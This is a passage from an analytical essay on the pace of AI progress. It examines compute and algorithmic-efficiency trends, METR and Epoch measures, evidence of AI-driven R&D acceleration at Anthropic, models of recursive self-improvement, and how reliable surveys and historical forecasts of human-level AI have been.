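The sceptics' position would be stronger if they could name an ability that machines can gain only through brain science. The examples from 2011 are no longer convincing. Any current chatbot can say that a tightrope walker has good balance, although it may be repeating something from its training text. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) lists more durable examples from Marcus, including deep learning's need for large amounts of data and its weak generalisation. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, and Llama 3's training text was about 100,000 times as long. Nobody knows how children learn from so little.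 This may be the best remaining reason to think that AI researchers have something important to learn from the brain, but so far they have made progress without it by using more text.

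## What drove AI's progress, and has it sped up?

Training on more text takes more computing power, and AI companies have increased theirs much faster than chips have become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Estimates for models since 2024 are less certain than those for earlier models.

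### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets?

Training compute is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI has estimated how fast each of these grew for leading models after 2018. The last column compounds Epoch's yearly growth rates over five years.

| | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 5.6-fold |
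| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 14-fold |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 8.4-fold |
| All three multiplied | 3.65-fold | about 640-fold |

(A direct estimate of the total gives 4.17-fold a year. The two differ because Epoch lacks some of the figures for some models.)

The first row shows speed, while the futurists relied on price. Price-performance for machine-learning chips rose at nearly the same rate as speed, doubling every 2.1 years, or 1.39-fold a year. Cheaper computing therefore explains roughly a fivefold increase over five years. The remaining factor of about 115 came from companies paying for more chips and running them for longer. On a fixed budget, the same 640-fold increase would have taken almost twenty years at the actual price trend, and more than nine even at Kurzweil's annual doubling.

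Kurzweil expected spending on computing to grow, but he did not predict that companies would spend many millions of dollars training one program. That spending more than made up for the slow fall in prices. Price-performance fell 77-fold short of his forecast, which matters a great deal to someone with $1,000 to spend but much less to a company with $100 million.

Spending on training runs cannot keep growing this fast for long. At these rates and a constant price per chip-hour, the cost of a run would rise from $100 million to nearly $12 billion in five years. Making runs longer will probably stop helping even sooner. Epoch AI expects that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that leading models will reach that length around 2027. If run length stopped growing and nothing else made up for it, the growth in the table would fall from 3.65-fold to 2.4-fold a year.

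### The same result with less computing

Companies have also learned to get more out of each operation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. One measure of it is the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That time fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. These gains tend to come from many small improvements. The Decoder describes a public contest to train a version of nanoGPT as fast as possible, in which 82 separate improvements made training 33 times faster.

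For a broader estimate, researchers collect many models and fit a curve that relates performance to training compute and release date. If one year's models match the previous year's performance with a third of the training compute, efficiency has tripled.

Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text, was improving threefold a year. For the whole training process, including later training on feedback and reasoning, a 2025 estimate was 3.5-fold a year and Ho's 2026 estimate was tenfold. The highest estimate, Aaron Scher's 60-fold a year, measures how quickly the computing needed to match an earlier model's performance falls. Matching a result is usually easier than achieving it first, so his figure is weak evidence of how fast the leaders are advancing.

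Efficiency gains also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining efficiency had improved 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest. Some new methods help only in large training runs, so part of the progress that seems to come from better ideas comes from having more computing power. If training compute stopped growing, efficiency would probably improve more slowly too.

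Training compute grows 4.17-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, which together give companies the equivalent of 12.5 times as much computing every year, or about 3.6 doublings. Cheaper chips, the trend Kurzweil had plotted most carefully, supply only roughly half of one doubling. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the total is 5.4 doublings and the chips' share falls to about 9 per cent. Kurzweil told Allen that software improves at least as fast as hardware, and he was right on all of these estimates.

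### Two yardsticks for ability

Computing and efficiency are inputs, so they don't show whether the models are improving faster. Any single test is a poor guide, because models soon score close to 100 per cent on it. Two measures are meant to avoid this problem.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale. It gives each model m an ability C and each test b a difficulty D and a steepness a, then chooses all these numbers together so that the formula

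expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

fits the known results as closely as possible. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5, which OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) released in August 2025, scores 150. A point has no natural meaning, and the index depends on which tests go into it. Most of them have answers that are easy to check, and companies may train their models with such tests in mind.

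METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to grasp. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half, so h is its 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter, and is a quarter of h if β is 1.

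A three-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. It doesn't mean that the model can do any three-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, unlike most office work. METR also has few very long tasks, and in May 2026, when the best models had already reached 16 hours, it said that estimates above that length were unreliable.

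Epoch's rule of thumb is that a gain of five ECI points corresponds to a doubling of METR's horizon, according to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post by the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam. A steady rise in ECI points therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

### A steeper line or a rising rate?

Both measures show progress speeding up around 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR's horizon doubled about every seven months over its full series from 2019. METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling every 89 days since 2024, while the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both put it at about four months. By the rule of thumb, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months and 15 points means one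 every four months, so the two measures agree fairly well. The 89-day figure is an outlier. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent horizons by up to a fifth, and a fit over only two years is sensitive to the last few models.

The break came at about the time companies began training models to reason through problems. A new method like that could raise the growth rate once and leave it there, but the claim of accelerating returns needs the rate to go on rising. Suppose that in one case the index gains 15 points every year, and in another the yearly gain starts at 15 and grows by a quarter each year:

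| Years after the break | One-time rise: points gained | Horizon | Rising rate: points gained | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 8 times as long | 15 | 8 times as long |
| 2 | 30 | 64 times | 34 | 108 times |
| 3 | 45 | 512 times | 57 | about 2,800 times |

After two years the difference is four points, which a few unusual test results could produce or hide.

The scores of public models fit the one-time rise in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 166. That is 16 points more than GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, or almost exactly 15 points a year. If the rate had doubled again in August 2025, the best score would have reached about 180 by September 2026.

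Revenue growth looks more like an acceleration, but the combined figure can mislead. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the average rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. If one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it makes up most of the total, which would be a real acceleration for the industry.

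### METR's findings inside Anthropic

The best evidence for a second increase appeared on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and about 15 Anthropic employees gave interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes the comparison that Anthropic made as much progress on tests in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

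The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main figure, from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and 1.4 when it included models from other companies. A figure of 1.1 would be hard to tell from no change.

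The case for a recent acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. The blogger TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in spring 2026, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation. Internal models are informative, but including them can make progress look faster than it was unless every model is dated in the same way. If a chart dates older models by their release and the newest by the end of training three months earlier, fifteen months of steady progress would appear to take twelve, a 1.25-fold acceleration.

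METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other causes were more important in late 2025. If so, AI alone had raised the pace about 1.7-fold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's reservations, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Slow progress in those years would make later progress look faster by comparison.

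Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details might show other companies how to go faster. That worry is sensible, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a report of rapid progress could help the sale. METR takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. According to TheZvi, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation.

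### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic published its own figures in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. According to the summary in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before early 2025, and each employee was producing eight times as much code. In September Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Naam points out that the chart with the September figures shows no work that AI had completed entirely by itself.

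Writing eight times as much code yields less than eight times as much progress. A reader commenting on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR considers a team that spends half its time coding, where every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to try. Even if coding took no time, the team could only double its useful output. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that the amount of other work per piece of code is not fixed, or that much of the extra code is worth less than the old.

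Anthropic's employees believe that AI helps them far more than the test scores suggest. In informal polls in October, they estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, noting that people answer such questions inaccurately. Still, both figures could be true. If AI made 45 per cent of the necessary work 12 times faster and the rest took as long as before, the company as a whole would move 1.7 times as fast.

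OpenAI's figures are similarly mixed. According to Epoch AI, its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's use rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. But researchers may use a lot of AI on work of little value. Naam prefers OpenAI's record of real research tasks. On those that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. He estimates their 80 per cent horizon at about 15 minutes, while the rule of thumb implies about four hours on METR's tasks for a model of that period.

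Naam is right that tests overstate what the models can do, and he admits that the two sets of tasks are different. But his data end in July, and spending per researcher roughly quadrupled between then and late August. Willison guesses that this was because staff gained access to Astra. Records from autumn would be a better test of whether the models still can't do longer tasks.

Google's leaders have made similar claims without giving figures. The personal newsletter *2027*, by The Random Archivist, reports that Google's Sundar Pichai told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the training and release of the company's models. It also says that OpenAI rated a newer version of Astra "High" for self-improvement in November. Such a rating describes what a model might be able to do, not how fast OpenAI's research is going.

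### Is the feedback strong enough?

People call this feedback "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term for any case in which AI helps to build better AI, even if the gains soon fade. Others reserve it for AI that builds its successors without people. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if companies add no more staff or chips.

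Their model repairs the main gap in Kurzweil's equations, which left out the possibility that ideas get harder to find. It relies on elasticities. The elasticity of one thing with respect to another is the percentage by which the first rises when the second rises by 1 per cent. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, C the ability of AI models, and Ȧ the amount by which efficiency improves each year. Progress in efficiency sustains its own acceleration if

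(elasticity of Ȧ to A) + (elasticity of Ȧ to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because the easy discoveries come first. The product that follows is the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make better models, which help find better algorithms. If the three numbers are 0.2, 1 and 0.5, the sum is 0.2 + (1 × 0.5) = 0.7, and the growth rate would fall without more staff or chips. If models become twice as useful in research, the middle number becomes 2, the sum becomes 1.2, and the growth rate rises even without more staff or chips.

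Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's ability in ECI points and calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Based on engineers' reports since coding agents appeared, they estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent and rising, which gives the loop roughly 60 per cent of the strength it needs. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

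A loop this weak can still make progress faster, so their result is compatible with METR's. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, and adds that the loop could become self-sustaining before anyone sees progress speed up. A doubled pace at Anthropic could therefore be the start of a rising rate or a second one-time rise.

There are good reasons why an acceleration might stop. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computing that stage needs, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient, and no further gains are possible. AI may also be using up the easiest improvements, as Cunningham and Shetty (2026) suggest in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares AI to a robot that can reach only the lower branches. When METR gave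 six models an already well-optimised version of the nanoGPT contest, they made only small contributions. But those models were from the first part of 2026, and as models become more capable every few months, they will keep finding improvements that were previously out of reach.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to do that. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went in three years from unreliable addition to solving famous problems through persistence. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reply that each unit of progress in AI has cost more than the last. Both views could be right as long as investors keep paying the rising cost.

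### Naam's argument from difficulty

Naam had made a more sweeping argument in 2014, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam pointed to chemistry problems in which doubling the size of a molecule can multiply the calculation many times over. He argued that if designing intelligence is similar, and the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, then an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

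The 70 per cent comes from the square root of 2, which is about 1.4, or 70 per cent of 2. But the same rule would let a team with an intelligence of 1 build only an AI with an intelligence of 1, so the AI in the example could never have existed. Naam's follow-up post avoids this by assuming that an intelligence of 1 can build an intelligence of 2. Each new generation then has an intelligence of 2 × √N, where N is the intelligence of its designer. The sequence runs 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and levels off at 4.

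That ceiling appears only because every generation gets the same time and starts again from nothing. Real researchers build on earlier work. If reaching intelligence N takes N² units of work in total, and an AI of intelligence N does N units a year, then

d(N²)/dt = N, which gives dN/dt = ½

Intelligence rises by the same amount every year, with no ceiling and no explosion. If difficulty were only proportional to N, growth would be exponential, as in Kurzweil's simple model. Faster growth would require difficulty to rise more slowly than intelligence. This is consistent with Naam's conclusion that a runaway needs unusually favourable conditions, but not with his claim that progress must stall.

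Gwern disputes an earlier step in the argument. The discouraging results in complexity theory mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible, even though finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of an intractable problem. Chess and Go are hard in the same formal sense, and machines now beat the best human players at both. Gwern adds that a small advantage on each task can compound into a large one, and that Naam assumed a fixed amount of computing power when a capable AI could obtain more.

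The reply about exact answers is convincing, and Naam's general appeal to complexity can't show how hard it is to improve AI. The point about resources is a weaker reply to Naam, because an AI that needs ever more chips to keep improving depends on factories, power stations and investors, which expand much more slowly than software runs.

In 2026 Naam replaced the analogy with data. He now accepts that AI will far surpass people in fields where a machine can check every answer, and expects it to improve itself without human help at some point. But he estimates that this loop of self-improvement has only 10 to 20 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply about 60 per cent. Both estimates came out before METR's report, and Naam's case rested partly on there being no sign of acceleration, which is now harder to maintain. Data on how much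 computing AI companies devote to running models as researchers, and how fast that is growing, would help to settle the matter, but Cunningham and colleagues found none that was public.

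## When did others expect human-level AI, and how reliable were such dates?

In 2009 nobody had measurements of AI progress like those Epoch AI and METR now publish, so anyone who named a year for human-level AI relied mostly on judgement. Kurzweil had settled on 2029 and Legg on 2025. That December, Legg also tried to work out how sure he was of his date.

### Legg's range of dates

Legg still thought 2025 the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, but his average, or expected, year was 2028. He gave a 90 per cent probability to the years from 2018 to 2036. The average was later than the most likely year because he thought such AI was very unlikely to arrive before 2018 but might well arrive in the 2030s. He said the later average did not mean he had become more pessimistic.

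At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows an ordinary bell curve. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that logarithm, and the wait starts in 2010, then

most likely wait = e^(μ − σ²) = 15 years

average wait = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18 years

The average wait divided by the most likely wait is e^(3σ²/2) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median wait, e^μ, is then about 17 years, so the even-odds date is the end of 2026. The shortest range that contains 90 per cent of this curve runs from 2018 to about 2037, with about 2 per cent of the probability before it and 8 per cent after. Legg gave almost the same range.

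Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, objected in the comments that the range was too narrow. He doubted that most people with similar ability and knowledge of AI and neuroscience would give such closely clustered dates. If they wouldn't, he argued, Legg needed to explain why they disagreed before he could be 90 per cent sure of an 18-year window. Shulman gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who knew both fields well and disagreed very strongly.

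Legg answered that few people followed theoretical neuroscience, wanted to use it to design AI and also thought about exponential growth in computing. The very few he had asked gave roughly similar dates, though he admitted the sample was probably biased. He wrote of Tenenbaum, "Let's hope that he's right", and added that cognitive science was unlikely to help much in building AI. When Shulman pressed him, Legg said he had not had much exposure to cognitive science. Shulman seems to have had the stronger argument. People who hope to build AI from neuroscience and expect computing to keep growing exponentially will naturally expect AI soon, so their agreement is weak evidence for their dates.

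Legg, now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, has pushed back the date by which he gives AGI a 50 per cent chance by only a year or two since 2009. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks.) In October 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. In December 2025 he gave the same odds for "minimal AGI", meaning a system that can do the intellectual tasks people can typically do.

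He did not claim that human-level AI had arrived in 2025. In 2009, however, he had also predicted that sceptics would deny its arrival when it happened. That may prove true, but it would be a poor defence of the date, because people would also deny that human-level AI had arrived if it had not.

### What surveys of researchers found

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of people when they expected "high-level machine intelligence". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), posted online long after the survey, defines this as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which its probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The table gives the median answers.

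| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

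The overall date of 2040 comes largely from participants in the AGI conferences, who supplied more than two-fifths of the replies. The other three groups gave dates around 2050. People who attend AGI conferences probably think AGI is more achievable than most of their colleagues do, and the most-cited authors, who had less reason to be enthusiasts, mostly did not reply.

AI Impacts has since run a larger series of surveys, and its respondents now expect human-level AI much sooner. Its definition is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation.

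| When AI Impacts asked | 50% chance for every task | Years away | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The latest survey results came out in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2024 date for every task is close to Müller and Bostrom's 2040 but refers to a much harder achievement, so researchers' expectations have shifted further than the two dates suggest.

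The largest change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Part of the change could also come from asking different people. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had recently published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts widened the group to researchers from six conferences and journals. The questions stayed almost the same across these surveys. The table omits a 2019 survey by other researchers because they reworded the questions.

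*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how AI Impacts calculates its date. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each reply, averages the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50 per cent, rather than taking the median reply. Fitting and combining the curves both require judgement, and when researchers disagree, a few replies can move the final date by decades. Suppose 51 researchers are certain that AI will arrive by 2035 and 49 are certain that it will take until after 2100. The average passes 50 per cent by 2035, but if two of the 51 switched to the later date, it would not do so until after 2100.

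Real replies are less polarised, but the dates for occupations show a milder form of the problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the report on the 2023 survey, gives a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and a 50 per cent chance by 2116. Between those dates the combined curve rises by an average of half a percentage point a year, so a shift of five points in average opinion moves the date by about ten years.

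The two columns of dates also contradict each other. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the latest survey, the date for tasks was 2042 and the date for occupations was 2098, 56 years later. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though the two questions were worded differently and answered by different researchers. Perhaps "every task" makes people imagine a list of puzzles, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and judges. In *2022 AI expert survey results*, AI Impacts conceded that leaving out the question about occupations biased its headline date, and quoting 2042 without 2098 likewise favours an early date.

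### Who answered, and when

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey. About 10 per cent of the people replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew on.

That may have made the dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they also have money and careers invested in rapid progress, so it isn't clear whose dates deserve more weight. *Artificial General Intelligence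 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a possible bias towards earlier dates, since people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The researchers replied before most of the improvement in coding agents, and they might well give earlier dates now. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it learned from. Of these researchers, 22 per cent said AGI already exists, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five years.

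The poll is small, and its definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts', so the results don't show that expectations have jumped from 2042 to about 2030. The answer depends heavily on what people count as AGI. A fifth of the researchers polled said that AGI is already here, which would make Legg's date of 2025 correct, but by stricter standards that date is far too early.

Researchers also disagree about clearly defined milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at about 81 per cent or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30 per cent or lower.

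### The collection of old predictions

Researchers had been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Armstrong and Sotala studied how typical such predictions were in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They used a collection that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had made for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. Wang and Potter had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date.

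Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year for human-level AI. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. When someone predicted only a partial AI or a superhuman one, he kept their date unadjusted. He had to use his own judgement for phrases such as "during this century". These rules make the predictions comparable but discard anything the forecasters said about their uncertainty, so Legg's careful range and a journalist's guess would each be recorded as a single year.

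Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' dates for human-level AI varied widely, often by fifty years, and seven were after 2100. But over a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their predictions. According to an old joke, AI is always twenty years away. The cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the researcher wrong during their current job.

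Legg and Kurzweil kept their dates fixed as the wait grew shorter, unlike the forecasters in the joke, who always say "twenty years" and so postpone the date every year. The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys moved their date closer. Their 2024 answer for tasks, 18 years, is within the suspicious range, but their earlier answer was 45 years.

The finding that attracted the most attention, that experts' predictions looked just like those of journalists and other amateurs, came from a faulty comparison. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced the mistake to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In that comparison, 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The figures for both groups are therefore unreliable and are not good evidence that experts know no more than amateurs.

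AI Impacts also cleaned up the collection by removing duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's opinion, and statements that were not about human-level AI. In the revised data, people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. People who made public predictions also expected human-level AI sooner than similar people who answered surveys, probably because someone who expects it in a century has little reason to write an article about it. The collection may therefore make the field as a whole look more overconfident than it was.

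### Did forecasters hope to be saved?

Some critics suspect that futurists expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Kurzweil, who hopes to live indefinitely and will be 81 in 2029, is an obvious target for this criticism, more so than Legg, who would be in his early fifties in the year he chose.

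Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of the dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which is not many more than luck would produce. If dates varied around the time of death with a standard deviation of 26 years, roughly that of the predicted years themselves, about eight of the 55, or 15 per cent, would fall within that window.

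This test covers only the claim about dates near the end of life. The looser claim that forecasters expect AI within their lifetimes is harder to test, because a 30-year-old who honestly expects AI in twenty years also fits it. But if people adjusted their forecasts to match their lifetimes, older forecasters should predict shorter waits. In AI Impacts' revised data, the predicted wait had almost no relation to age. Individual forecasters may still engage in wishful thinking, but it doesn't seem to explain the dates in general.

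### Lessons from famous predictions

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to distrust predicted dates for human-level AI even before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone predicting human-level AI is predicting a unique event and may wait decades for the result.

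A companion study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), looked closely at five cases. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Their forecast was far too optimistic, even though they were among the best computing experts alive, had divided the work sensibly and had already built working systems.

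In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy. He predicted that early successes and grand claims would lead to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and for the next few decades he was largely right. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions astoundingly prescient, although they conclude that every reasonable test would have favoured the Dartmouth group over him.

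The credit Dreyfus gets for recognising that decent chess programs were a long way off is a little generous, because an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967. He also argued that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of ordinary language, which language models now handle well. His record looks excellent after about twenty years but much weaker after sixty, so how we judge a forecaster depends on when we do it.

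The study includes practical advice for judging a forecast before its date arrives:

- Turn it into something that events could contradict. The philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of certain statements about itself. A testable version is that advanced AI will have trouble reasoning about itself.
- Look for unstated assumptions, such as that the software will be ready when the hardware is.
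- Imagine that history had gone differently, and ask whether the argument would still work. The economist Robin Hanson predicted the next economic revolution from the dates of earlier ones, including farming and industry. But industry might have started much later if Europe had lacked coal, so the dates look too accidental to extend. Moore's law survives the same test better, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and no catastrophe.
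- Separate "grind" from "insight". People can often estimate how long hard work will take, but nobody knows when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis.
- Judge an outsider's argument as if a stranger had written it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the author was Warren Buffett, the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

The distinction between grind and insight is the most useful one for assessing Legg's forecast. He expected supercomputers to keep getting faster, which depended on grind, but his forecast also required better algorithms, which depended on insight, and he had no trend to extrapolate for those. Since then, AI companies have made much of their progress by spending more on computing and accumulating small improvements, which is closer to grind and therefore easier to extrapolate. Researchers still disagree about whether this will be enough to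 reach AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52 per cent thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66 per cent said that AGI exists or will within five years. At least 18 per cent must therefore have given both answers, and most of them were presumably predicting the date of a breakthrough that has not yet happened.

### Does a poor record count against a new forecast?

One argument for judging new forecasts by the record of old ones is that the failed forecasters had good arguments too. Simon knew as much about AI as anyone alive, and the Dartmouth proposal would have passed most of the tests on Armstrong and colleagues' list. On this view, if good and bad forecasts look alike in advance, a new one deserves roughly as much confidence as the old ones turned out to merit, however convincing it seems. Saying that the evidence is better now doesn't help much, because forecasters in the 1960s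 and 1980s said the same.

The opposing argument is that a run of failed forecasts shows some people were too early, but is weak evidence about someone who chose a later date for different reasons. Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must be a failure, and no forecast can yet have succeeded. Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failed predictions in 2012, but the other 80 could not yet be judged because their dates were still ahead. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, the forecasts for 1980 would still be wrong and the forecasts for 2030 would be right, but the record in 2012 would have looked just as it did.

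The unreliability of such predictions is also a reason to doubt late dates, as Yudkowsky's reply to Aaronson implied. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date, early or late.

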